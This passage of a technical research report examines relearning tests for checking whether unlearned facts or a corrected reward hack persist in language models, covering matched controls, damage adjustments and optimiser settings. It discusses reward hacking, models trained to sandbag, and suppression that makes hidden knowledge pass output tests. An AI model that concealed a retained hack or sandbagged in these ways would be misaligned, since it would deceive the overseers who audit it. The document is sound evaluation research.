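Unlearning can also make an answer less probable than it would be in a model that never learned it. Kaleem found this in every unlearned model, including the suppressed anchors. The absent anchor gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. A model that divided its probability evenly among the 12 cities would give −2.5, so the absent anchor was usually confident in a wrong city. The NPO models were much lower, averaging −33 and −36 nats on GPT-2 and falling 23 to 46 nats below the absent anchor on Qwen3. RMU had the smallest drop below the absent anchor, nearly 8 nats, which still makes the true city typically more than 2,000 times less probable.

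Some of this was general damage, because NPO also lowered the log-probability of the right answers for the control people by 10 to 17 nats. For the forgotten people, it fell by a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. This extra drop was clearly above zero for every unlearned model, including RMU, whose drop was almost entirely specific to the forgotten people. Measuring it requires only the probabilities that the tested model and a never-taught model assign to the answer.

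A very low probability shows that training pushed the model away from the answer, but not that the answer is still stored. Kaleem did not include a never-taught model put through the same unlearning, which would match the corrected sibling in the two-by-two design. Such a model would probably also give the answer a very low probability. For a reward hack, the measure could show that correction left a model different from one that never hacked, but not that the hack survived.

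In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) found the same overshoot in a larger set of small models. They taught nine models from five families a few invented facts, using five random seeds for each model, and built a matching reference that was never taught the facts for each of the 45 combinations. NPO and gradient ascent raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the reference's level. Methods designed to restore the model's earlier state stayed about twice as close to the reference overall.

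Another result from Yang and Yeung shows incomplete unlearning, although Kaleem cites it as a case of overshoot. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, however, their loss on the facts they were meant to forget was 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned. A lower loss means a higher probability, so these models had kept some of the knowledge.

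An output test will also miss suppression that happens to make a forgotten answer about as improbable as it is in the reference model. Yang and Yeung first checked that their output test could tell known models apart, and it rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. They then hid the facts by subtracting a fixed amount from the output score of each forgotten answer, which left the knowledge intact. The test accepted the resulting model in 28 of the 45 cases, and 12 still passed after they added further output checks, because the subtraction had brought the answer's probability close to the reference's. Only relearning revealed the difference in the earlier experiment with Korean, and Yang and Yeung note that detecting the hidden facts in their models would also take relearning, or access to the models' internals.

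### What the known models don't cover

Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, although three were available. The AUROC between never-taught models stayed within about 0.06 of 0.5 for most other measures, but for two measures on Qwen3 it ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. If relearning gain varies that much, the NPO result on Qwen3 could be due to chance. A reference can also change noticeably when rebuilt. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt theirs three times for one model in each family, at least one fact in ten shifted by 0.8 to 2.9 nats, depending on the family.

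The facts were also very simple, with one-word answers, and the models had only 48 people to forget. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may store and lose information differently.

All the suppressed anchors hid the facts in the same way, behind retrained upper layers, so the test may miss other kinds of hiding. Those layers probably blocked many facts together, which suits a test that trains a model on some facts and measures its recall of others. Qian and colleagues' layered method tries to block groups of facts separately, which could defeat the test. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows in small artificial networks that recovery also depends on which parameters may change. Restoring a single parameter partly brought back a suppressed feature when the network's internal representation was fixed, but could fail when that representation had been free to adapt.

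Researchers have begun to use known cases for behaviours closer to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on models with various implanted hidden behaviours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports on models trained to underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored their full performance but sometimes also improved honest models, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

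To make a suppressed anchor for a reward hack, a developer could leave all of the hacking model's original weights alone and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to stop the hacking. Switching the adapter off restores the hacking model exactly, which proves that the hack is still there. This is safer than freezing the lower layers and correcting only the upper ones, because the tendency to hack might arise only in the upper layers, where the correction could remove it. The developer could then check whether the relearning test separates the model with the adapter on from one that never learned the hack.

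## Matching ability, starting behaviour and damage

A relearning test that separates known models can still give a misleading result for a new pair if the two models differ in something besides the hack. The differences that matter most are general ability, how often each model hacks before relearning starts, and damage from corrective training that slows all learning. Each one biases the result, and the direction can depend on how the researcher summarises the relearning curve.

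| How the corrected model differs from the control | Effect on steps to criterion | Effect on gain after a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| More able in general | Fewer, so too much of the hack seems to remain | Larger, so too much seems to remain |
| Hacks more often at the start | Fewer, so too much seems to remain | Smaller near the ceiling, so too little seems to remain |
| Damaged, so it learns everything slowly | More, so too little seems to remain | Smaller, so too little seems to remain |

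These errors can also cancel. A damaged model that still hacks occasionally may reach the criterion at the same time as the control, for reasons unrelated to how much of the hack is left.

### Choosing a capability-matched control

A capability-matched control is a comparison model with the same general ability as the corrected model and the same level of damage from training. The obvious candidate is the corrected sibling, which never learned the hack but went through the same correction. It may still be less damaged than the corrected model, because it had no hack to unlearn. The developer can save copies of the sibling throughout its correction, measure the ability and damage of each, and keep the copy closest to the corrected model. It is best to choose the copy before seeing any relearning curves, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that gives the expected result.

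The usual things to match are scores on general benchmarks and the loss on ordinary text, but both can miss important differences.

Benchmark noise can hide real differences in ability. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compared two unlearned versions of a small Llama model on 13 measures of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other abilities. Wherever a standard error could be calculated, the difference was at most 1.2 standard errors, and the paper concluded that general ability was intact. For a coding hack, the benchmark that matters most is probably HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One version scored 3.7 percentage points lower on it, a difference of 0.67 standard errors. The standard error was therefore about 5.5 points, so even a real difference of 10 points could go unnoticed.

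An unlearning method can leave a model's performance on general text intact while damaging it on material related to what the model was meant to forget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on the material to forget, on material from the same fields that the model should keep, and on general text. RMU left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, unchanged on general text but raised it roughly a hundredfold on the related material. If a developer matched a control to this model on general text alone, the control would be much better at predicting text in the area where relearning takes place. For a coding hack, the developer should also match the loss on honest solutions to similar programming tasks.

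A drop in ability may not come from the part of the correction that the developer suspects. CTRL, for example, is a defence that curates a model's training data. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that applying it caused a large drop on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark, but training on the same data without the curation also caused a large drop. Developers can detect this only by including a control that receives the same amount of ordinary training.

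Two models can also have the same score for different reasons. One may be undertrained and learn quickly, while the other is damaged and learns slowly. Since the test measures learning speed, the most direct check is to measure how quickly both models learn a different task.

### A harmless second task

The developer picks a task that is unrelated to the hack and that neither model has learned, such as an invented convention for naming variables, and trains both models on it with the same settings. If the corrected model also learns this task more slowly, at least part of its slowness in relearning the hack comes from being slower to learn in general.

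In the two-by-two example earlier, the corrected model relearned the hack in 220 steps and the corrected sibling needed 260, so savings were 15%. Suppose the sibling learns the naming convention in 100 steps and the corrected model takes 120, which is 20% slower. A sibling that was equally slow would need 260 × 1.2 = 312 steps to learn the hack, so

adjusted savings = 1 − (220/260) / (120/100) = 1 − 220/312 = 29%

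The estimate has nearly doubled. If the corrected model had learned the convention in 80 steps, adjusted savings would be 1 − 220/208 = −6%, and there would be no sign of the hack. Uncertainty about the harmless task also carries over to the savings estimate. A slowdown between 10% and 30% gives savings between 23% and 35%.

The calculation assumes that the damage multiplies the steps for both tasks by the same factor. This assumption fails if the correction taught the model to avoid test files, which would slow learning the hack but not the naming convention. It is safer to use several harmless tasks that take about as many steps to learn as the hack, including some that are more similar to the hack than others. If the slowdown differs between tasks, the developer can report the range.

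Weidemann and Kehoe did something similar when they taught their rabbits a new signal after extinction. In unlearning, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) comes fairly close. It trained a small language model, with and without a protection called GSU, on economics for two epochs and then on the forbidden material for ten. Afterwards, the protected version scored 5.1% on a measure of how much forbidden material it gave away, compared with 6.5% for the unprotected one. The experiment tested whether harmless training wears the protection down, and the result isn't corrected for how fast each version learned economics.

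The harmless task needs its own copy of the model, because harmless training can undo a correction. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, returned the baseline unlearned models to their original scores on questions about biological weapons.

A harmless task is most useful as a control when a method deliberately slows training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested such a method, SpecDef, against attempts to train a Llama model on dangerous biological knowledge. Skipping the unlearning step beforehand hardly changed the model's resistance, so slow relearning was not evidence that the knowledge was gone. If a method like this slows all training, the model will also learn a harmless task slowly, and adjusting for that will remove the apparent resistance to relearning.

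### Kaleem's matched band

Another approach is to compare models only when they have forgotten about as much and suffered about as much damage. Kaleem did this in the study of present, absent and suppressed anchors, where each model had to forget the birth cities of 48 invented people. An unlearned model qualified for comparison at its first checkpoint that met three conditions:

- It got at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, where guessing gives about 8%.
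- Its accuracy on the people it was meant to remember was at least 0.8 times that of the present anchor, which had gone through no unlearning.
- Its perplexity on a fixed set of ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the present anchor's.

Kaleem fixed these limits before the reported runs. The suppressed anchors met them easily, but several ordinary methods didn't. One of these was gradient difference, which raises the error on the facts to forget while continuing to train on the facts to keep.

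| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed anchors | Entered the band | Entered the band |
| NPO | Two of three seeds entered | One of three seeds entered; all three did with the perplexity limit at 1.35 |
| RMU | Never entered; accuracy on the forgotten cities stayed at 99% or more until perplexity passed the limit | Entered at the very edge, with 14.9% accuracy and 1.195 times the perplexity |
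| Gradient difference | Never entered | Never entered, even with the limit at 1.35 |

When gradient difference had reduced accuracy to 8% on Qwen3, perplexity was 1.40 times the present anchor's. Judged by accuracy alone, this would have been one of the most thorough corrections. Kaleem argues that a method's failure to enter the band is worth reporting.

The band makes the comparison fairer, but the models inside it are still not equal. Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 only after seeing the first Qwen3 run, and marks the NPO models chosen that way. Perplexity on ordinary sentences was also a poor guide to damage on facts like those the test uses. One NPO model had only 1.06 times the present anchor's perplexity, yet its log-probability for the true city was 10 nats below the absent anchor's for people no model had been taught about. For RMU, with a ratio of 1.195, the drop was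 only about 1 nat and could have been chance.

### Collapse mistaken for resistance

A badly damaged model may fail to relearn anything, which can look like perfect removal. Mandal and Gottwald saw this in an image network after gradient ascent. Ataee and Triantafillou found the same pattern in language models when they trained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 documents of the forgotten material for five epochs, using the same settings for each, and measured how much accuracy came back.

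| Condition after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points | Perplexity on general text, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 | About 100 to 1,000 |

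Accuracy barely rose in the top and bottom groups. The models in the top group had forgotten almost nothing, so they had little to regain. Those in the bottom group had lost most of their general ability. Ranking methods only by how little accuracy recovered would put both groups ahead of every method that changed the model without destroying most of its general ability.

Ataee and Triantafillou use a measure called CoFi to tell collapse from resistance. For each weight, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which indicates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They calculate how far the pattern of these averages has moved from the original model's. On general text it moved by 11 to 15% in the collapsed models and by about 2% or less in the working ones. Perplexity would have separated the two groups just as well in this experiment, and it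 is easier to measure.

A collapsed model may still hold the knowledge, or unlearning may have destroyed it along with everything else, so a low score doesn't show which. Ataee and Triantafillou also tried only one level of retraining, and a longer run might have restored some of the collapsed models.

Damage doesn't always slow relearning. In the biological-weapons experiment by Xiao and colleagues, RMU cut the model's score on the MMLU exam benchmark from 65.1 to 45.5, but retraining still raised accuracy on the held-out questions to 49.8%. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU left the MMLU score almost unchanged at 64.5, yet accuracy recovered only to 26.4%. A developer who used MMLU scores to adjust for damage would wrongly expect the RMU model to relearn more slowly than the other. The harmless second task avoids this problem because it measures learning speed directly.

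### Comparing models at the same starting accuracy

Xiao and colleagues' filter, MCU, seemed to improve on MLP Breaking with CIR, but the models they first compared had not forgotten equally well. On cyber weapons, the model without MCU started at 20.2% accuracy and rose 17.0 points after retraining, while the model with MCU started at 25.9% and rose only 5.7. Xiao and colleagues point out that such rises are hard to compare when the starting accuracies differ.

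They therefore saved a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning, retrained each copy separately, and compared the copies whose accuracy before retraining was nearly the same. These copies also had nearly the same loss on general text.

| Subject | Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Rise | Unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 96 |
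| Cyber weapons | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 | 208 |
| Biological weapons | Without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.5 | 154 |
| Biological weapons | With MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 231 |

Matching reduced MCU's advantage on cyber weapons from 11.3 points to 6.6, so unequal starts had accounted for about 40% of it. On biological weapons the advantage stayed at 4.0 points, as expected, because the original pair had started within a point of each other.

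At the same accuracy, though, the models with MCU had gone through 1.5 to 2.2 times as many unlearning steps, and the extra training could have contributed to their resistance. The held-out sets are also small, at about 41 questions on cyber weapons and 29 on biological weapons, so one question changes a score by 2 to 3 points.

### Corrections for an unequal start

Often no pair of checkpoints matches well enough, so the researcher has to correct for the difference afterwards. The simplest way is to subtract each model's starting level from its later score. Another is to divide that gain by the largest gain the model could have made from its starting level.

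Tang and Khanna did the second. If p₀ is the probability of the forgotten answers before relearning, pₜ the probability at a later measurement, and p_FT the probability in the original model that knew the answers, their score is

yₜ = (pₜ − p₀) / (p_FT − p₀)

A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means the model is back at its original level. Recovery was measured after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the area under this rescaled curve was averaged. For a reward hack, p_FT would be the original hacking model's hacking rate.

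The two corrections can give different results. Suppose the original model hacked on 90% of tasks, and ten steps of relearning take the corrected model from 20% to 60% and the control from 5% to 50%.

| Measure | Corrected model | Control | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 40 | 45 | Control |
| Share of the room left below 90% | 57% | 53% | Corrected model |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.8 nats | 2.9 nats | Control |

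The control gains more in log-odds, because going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, whereas going from 20% to 60% multiplies them by 6. No scale is neutral, but one partial remedy is to count how many steps the control takes to get from 20% to 60%. If the corrected model covers the same range in fewer steps, its head start can't be the only reason it finishes sooner. This comparison is also imperfect, because the control has already practised the hack by the time it reaches 20%.

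Subtracting the starting score is very misleading when that score is near the ceiling. In Zhou's experiment, facts that the model had once learned eventually relearned faster than control facts. But when Zhou measured the gains before the model had forgotten anything, the learned facts gained 4.89 nats less than the controls, because the model already gave their answers a very high probability and there was little left to gain. After 25 updates of training on other facts, they still gained 2.72 nats less, and after 50 they gained 0.21 nats more. At the first two points, a careless reader could have concluded that having learned a fact makes it harder to learn again.

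### Zhou's remaining gap

Zhou had hoped to start relearning once learned and control facts looked the same, but they never did. With widely spaced checkpoints, the smallest gap between them seemed to be 1.1 to 1.5 nats. Closer measurement showed a smaller gap after about 75 to 125 updates, but it was still roughly 0.4 nats. This was more than twice the relearning advantage of 0.177 nats that Zhou later reported, so the head start could easily explain all of that advantage.

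In one recipe, Zhou overwrote the facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate, which nearly closed the gap, reducing it to 0.09 nats. But the model then scored at chance on both groups of facts, and its perplexity had risen to about 1,900. The groups matched only because the model had stopped working, so Zhou excluded this recipe.

Instead, Zhou adjusted statistically, in two ways. The first was a regression across facts:

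savings = a + b × head start

Here the head start is how much higher a fact started when the model had previously learned it than when the same fact served as a control. If head starts explained the savings, facts with larger head starts would show larger savings (a positive slope, b), and facts with no head start would show almost none (an intercept, a, near zero). Zhou found slopes of −0.181, −0.039 and 0.007 for the three seeds and a positive intercept for each, which doesn't fit that explanation.

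The second adjustment compared learned and control facts that started at the same level, using smoothed curves of gain against starting level. This increased the advantage from 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats to 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats, respectively. The increase makes sense if a higher start leaves less room to gain, because plain subtraction then understates the savings.

Zhou measured the head start with different question wordings from those used for the savings. With the same wordings, chance errors would create a relationship between the two. If a learned fact happened to score too high at the start, its head start would look too large and its gain too small.

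Neither adjustment is conclusive. If few facts had a head start of exactly zero, the regression extrapolates beyond the data. The smoothed comparison needs enough learned and control facts at the same starting levels. Zhou concludes only that the advantage remains after adjusting for the measured behaviour.

### An equivalence margin below the seed noise floor

Zhou had also set a formal rule for when learned and control facts counted as equivalent. One condition required an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.03 or less between the probabilities that two models gave to the eight possible answers. This distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The lowest value in any run that left the model working was about 0.042, and Zhou at first thought the training had failed.

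The rule was at fault because its limit of 0.03 was below the seed noise floor for this distance, which was 0.040 (confidence interval 0.039 to 0.041). Even two models that differed only in random seed would have counted as different, so no training recipe could reasonably have met the limit.

Zhou advises measuring the distance between models with the same history before choosing a margin. That distance is the smallest margin that makes sense, but it doesn't show how large a difference would be harmless in practice. The rule also has to specify the wording of the questions, because different wordings put to a single model gave answers 0.191 apart.

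Two models can differ even when the distance between them is close to the floor. The lowest distance between learned and control facts, 0.042, was almost at the floor, yet learned facts always kept an advantage of about 0.4 nats or more. Small differences that all point the same way can give one model a head start, and an average distance doesn't distinguish them from random differences.

Relearning speed varies between seeds even when models have the same history. Tang and Khanna trained three seeds of a model unlearned with SimNPO, and three more with an added term, CLReg, that pushes the model's internal activity on forgotten material away from its activity on the rest. The average areas under the rescaled relearning curves were 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324 without the term, and 0.241, 0.218 and 0.224 with it. Models with the same history differed by at most 0.042, while the closest two models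 from different groups were 0.069 apart, so the slower relearning is unlikely to be seed noise. For NPO, the areas were 0.068 without the term and 0.077 with it, a difference too small to interpret without more seeds. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation, and Zhou considers three too few for a proper confidence interval.

### Whether to adjust for the starting level at all

A serious objection to these adjustments is that they can remove part of what the test is meant to measure. If part of a hack survives correction, it may make the model both hack slightly more often before relearning and relearn faster. The higher starting rate is then an effect of the surviving hack, so adjusting for it removes some of that effect. Statisticians make the same objection to controlling for anything the treatment itself has changed.

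Suppose a corrected model hacks on 3% of tasks before relearning, a matched never-trained reference hacks on none, and savings are 30% before adjusting for this difference and 10% after. A developer who wants to know how soon the hack might return in later training needs the 30% figure, because the corrected model's head start will shorten the process. The 10% figure is the one needed to judge whether the weights hold more of the hack than the model's behaviour reveals. If 3% is clearly above the seed noise floor, it shows without any relearning test that the correction was incomplete.

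Matching on the starting level can also select unusual cases. A control fact that starts high without having been taught is probably easy to learn, while a learned fact that has fallen to the same level may be hard. Comparing the two would understate the savings. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage stayed positive after both adjustments and increased in the smoothed comparison, so over-adjustment didn't create the result.

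The same objection applies to adjusting for damage. If the correction weakened the model's ability to edit files, and the hack depends on that ability, then a control with equally weak file editing will also learn the hack slowly. The comparison would then leave out protection that the correction does provide, at least until further training restores the skill. Matching on general text and unrelated tasks is less likely to hide this protection than matching on the skills the hack uses, but it also adjusts for less of the damage. Reporting savings with and without each adjustment shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

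## How learning rate, optimiser and model size change the measured gap

The measured gap between two well-matched models can be large, small or absent, depending on how the tester runs the relearning. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into updates, so both affect how many steps separate the two models. Model size can also mislead the tester, because a larger model usually learns faster whatever its history, so it can seem to have kept a hack that is gone.

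### A simple model of relearning speed

Suppose a model starts at a distance d from having fully relearned the hack, and every update closes the same fraction of what is left. After t updates the remaining distance is

d · exp(−kt)

where k is the learning speed. If the model counts as having relearned the hack once the distance falls to e, then

steps to criterion = ln(d/e) / k

This is only an illustration, but it isolates the effect of speed. Set e at 0.1, start a never-trained reference at a distance of 10, and start the corrected model, which has kept some of the hack, at 5. Savings are 1 − ln(50)/ln(100), or 15%, at any k, because k cancels. The difference in steps is ln(2)/k, which depends heavily on k:

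- At k = 0.01, the corrected model finishes 69 steps sooner, when the reference needs about 460.
- At k = 0.1, it finishes 7 steps sooner, when the reference needs 46.
- At k = 1, it finishes less than one step sooner, and both models are done before step 5. A tester who measures every 5 steps sees no difference.

The 15% also depends on the criterion. Savings for the same two models are 30% with e at 1 and 10% with e at 0.01. Tran and Woo add up the model's excess error over the whole run, so they don't have to choose a criterion. In this example the sum is d/k, so the corrected model's sum is half the reference's and savings are 50%, again at any k.

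### Where real training departs from the simple model

Gradient descent produces this curve in one special case, when the error is a parabola along a single direction in which the weights have to move. If the parabola has curvature λ and the learning rate is η, each update multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is small, k is about ηλ, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the speed. Above η = 2/λ, each update passes the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the model gets worse.

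A real model has a huge number of directions with different curvatures. The steepest one limits how high the learning rate can go, and the flattest ones then take a long time to finish. Tran and Woo use this to put an upper limit on their measure:

relearning delay ≤ (λ₁ / λₘ) × (loss at the start − lowest possible loss)

Here λ₁ is the largest curvature and λₘ the smallest. With a learning rate of 1/λ₁, each step closes only a fraction λₘ/λ₁ of the remaining distance along the flattest direction. Summing the fraction of the initial distance left before each step gives the ratio λ₁/λₘ. A model can therefore relearn slowly because it starts far away or because the curvatures are very unequal, but only the starting distance is evidence of what it has forgotten.

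The proof assumes plain gradient descent and an error surface with a single valley, which language models don't have. Tran and Woo also define the measure relative to a particular learning algorithm. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each weight's updates separately and can offset some of the unequal curvature. A model that relearns slowly under plain gradient descent may therefore relearn quickly under Adam.

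Reinforcement learning also departs from the simple model because a model earns reward only for hacks it actually tries, so it can't start learning from them until it tries one by chance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports how the starting probability affected a 7-billion-parameter model trained towards a target behaviour in mathematical reasoning. The ordinary model showed the behaviour 3.9% of the time at the start, and a copy prepared by supervised fine-tuning showed it 26.6% of the time. Both ended above 85% with dense rewards, which give partial credit, but only the prepared copy acquired the behaviour with sparse rewards. If a reference model never reaches the criterion, it has no step count, so savings can't be calculated.

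Even when both models relearn the behaviour, most of the gap between them can come from the wait for the first hack. Suppose each update uses 64 attempts. A corrected model that hacks once in 1,000 attempts takes about 16 updates to produce its first hack, and a reference model that hacks once in 10,000 takes about 157. If both then need another 50 updates, savings are 1 − 66/207, or 68%. A test on a few hundred tasks before relearning would probably have found no hacking in either model. A higher learning rate doesn't shorten the wait, but supervised training on recorded hacks avoids it, because every update then contains examples of the hack.

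### The same models at different learning rates

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues repeated one relearning test under different settings. They took a Llama model with about a billion parameters and applied unlearning methods to remove a tenth of the TOFU material on invented authors. The never-trained reference model had learned only the other nine-tenths. The paper compares RMU, NPO and its own method, FRP, which deletes weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the rest.

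Chen and colleagues trained each model for one pass through the forgotten and retained material together, then measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly given the beginning. The table gives the reference's score at each learning rate and how far above or below it each unlearned model scored.

| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Reference's score | RMU | NPO | FRP |
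|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 0.060 | −0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.015 | +0.042 | +0.033 |
| 1 | 0.068 | +0.393 | +0.069 | +0.052 |
| 2 | 0.103 | +0.508 | +0.156 | +0.075 |
| 5 | 0.135 | +0.223 | +0.135 | +0.072 |
| 10 | 0.109 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.020 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks like the most thorough correction, scoring below the reference model, which never saw the material. At twice that rate, it is by far the worst of the three methods. At the highest rate, the three methods score almost the same, but only because the training damaged every model. The reference model's score on a combined measure of general usefulness fell from 0.593 to 0.446.

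Chen and colleagues keep only the settings that raise extraction strength by at least 0.10 in at least one unlearned model. Discarding ineffective settings makes sense, but this rule judges them by the models under test, so it might reject a good setting if all of those models had truly lost the material. A better check uses a suppressed anchor, a model known to retain the behaviour without showing it. The tester can keep the settings that bring the behaviour back in the anchor without much damage to its other abilities. Chen and colleagues also used a single random seed throughout, so the smaller differences between NPO and FRP could be noise.

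They also tried five optimisers, all at the highest rate in the table. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered almost nothing for any method, and adding momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, barely helped. Adafactor damaged all the models, halving the reference's usefulness to 0.297. AdamW, the variant of Adam used for the table, also caused damage at this rate. Only Adagrad worked well, taking RMU to 0.597 and leaving its usefulness intact.

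Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate, but their experiment can't show this because the same learning rate produces different step sizes in different optimisers. SGD changes a weight by the learning rate times the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Adam also divides by the typical size of recent gradients, so it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate itself. If a weight's gradients are typically 0.001, Adam moves it about a thousand times as far as SGD does. SGD would probably have recovered the material at a much higher learning rate, just as AdamW took RMU to 0.611 at a fifth of the learning rate used in the optimiser test.

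### One rate for all models or the best rate for each

Many researchers use a single learning rate for every model. Ataee and Triantafillou used 10⁻⁵, the low end of the range that they say usually produces recovery. They argue that a relearning test should use little computation, so that it measures how easily the behaviour returns and not how much went into retrieving it. Tang and Khanna also used 10⁻⁵ for every model, so that only the starting weights would differ.

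Using one learning rate for every model keeps the procedure identical, but that rate may suit one model better than another. Ataee and Triantafillou claim only that their test ranks the methods correctly at a fixed budget, not that it measures absolute resistance. The RMU result shows that even the ranking can reverse when the rate doubles. The right range of rates also depends on the retraining data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that retraining undid unlearning at rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ with harmful data, but between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ with benign data.

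Lee and colleagues instead used a worst-case rule in their experiments on Korean and arithmetic. They retrained every model at ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and, every five steps, took the highest performance any of the ten runs had reached. The rule suits their aim of finding out what a determined adversary could recover. Applied to Chen and colleagues' five rates, it gives gaps of 0.476 for RMU, 0.135 for NPO and 0.072 for FRP. The best rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ for RMU and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the reference, so no single rate would have given both models their best result.

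A worst-case curve takes the best score from ten runs at each step, so it can combine several runs, such as one that rises quickly and then collapses and another that rises slowly and ends higher. The step at which the curve first reaches a criterion, however, comes from a single run, the fastest of the ten. Taking the best of ten noisy results also raises the score, and raises it more for a model whose results vary more between runs. Selecting the best score also favours fast learning, so the difference in steps may become too small to measure, although Lee and colleagues' gap was wide enough to be still measurable.

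A tester can also tune the learning rate for each model on something other than the hack, such as the harmless second task, so that each model gets a suitable rate that wasn't chosen using the result. Each model should get the same number of trials, because more trials make a lucky result more likely. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) likewise gives each unlearning method five trials on a fixed grid of learning rates. *TamperBench* automates a search for the most harmful retraining of each model within a limit on lost ability, which is closer to the worst-case rule. With separate tuning, however, one step no longer means the same amount of training for both models.

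The choice of rule depends on the question. A developer worried about deliberate misuse needs the worst case. To find out whether any of the hack survived, it is better to run both models at every rate in the grid and check whether the corrected model relearns faster at every rate that works. Agreement across all ten rates, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, is much stronger evidence than a gap at one rate.

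### Optimiser state, warm-up and decay

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out minor corrections, it updates them at every step from the new gradient g:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

change in weight = −η × m / √v

If the tester continues from the corrected model's saved training state, both averages carry over. The first, m, keeps moving the weights in the direction of the correction at first, but only about a third of its old value remains after ten steps. The second, v, takes around 700 steps to lose half its old value. If the gradients at the end of the correction were a tenth as large as those at the start of relearning, the old v would be far too small for the new gradients. By the fifteenth step, each weight would move about five times as far per step as with a fresh optimiser. A reference with a fresh optimiser would then look much slower for a reason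 unrelated to the hack. Resetting the optimiser for every model avoids this.

A fresh optimiser's first updates are based on only one or two noisy gradients, so training usually starts with a warm-up period in which the learning rate rises gradually. Lee and colleagues used a single warm-up step. Plantinga and colleagues used 12,000 warm-up updates in the main training of their speech models but 1,000 for relearning, because the models were already well trained.

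In the simple model, with k proportional to the learning rate, a warm-up of 100 steps delays each model by 50 steps. If k is 0.01 after the warm-up, this delay reduces savings from 15% to 14%. If both models finish relearning within the warm-up, progress grows with the square of the number of steps, and savings fall to 1 − √0.85, or 8%.

Lowering the learning rate during the test has the opposite effect, because late steps then achieve less than early ones, which delays the slower model more. Ataee and Triantafillou let the rate fall steadily to zero, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also used a falling rate. If the rate in the simple model starts at the level that gives k = 0.01 and falls steadily to zero over 1,000 steps, the corrected model finishes at step 534 and the reference at step 719, so savings rise from 15% to 26%. If it falls to zero over 900 steps, the reference never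 finishes. Keeping the rate constant after warm-up avoids the problem. Summing the learning rates of all the steps, instead of counting the steps, would also restore the 15% here.

Learning rate decay before the test also matters, because small late updates may be unable to overwrite what a model learned earlier. Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual late decay in their main training so that it could not preserve traces of the first language. This made their German models somewhat less accurate, since one extra epoch with a falling rate would have reduced the word error rate from 6.17% to 5.34%. They note that earlier work on image networks found that the lasting effects of early training were weaker without the decay, but still present.

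If a developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of a correction, more of the hack may remain for the same reason. That is a real property of the corrected model, not an error in the test, but the corrected sibling should go through the same schedule.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when models relearn so fast that the test can't separate them. In one example, from *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a language model with about 810,000 parameters to recite a secret, edited different parts of it to suppress the secret, and then retrained each version on the secret. They counted a model as recovered once it gave the secret a probability above 0.90.

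| Part of the model edited | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrices in the attention layers | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrices and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding | 2 |

The unedited model still recited the secret, so it met the criterion before any retraining, and the two steps recorded for it can't be the time it took to learn the secret. The model with edited value matrices took one step. That gives savings of 50% against the unedited model, but a difference of one step can't show that the edited model retained the secret better.

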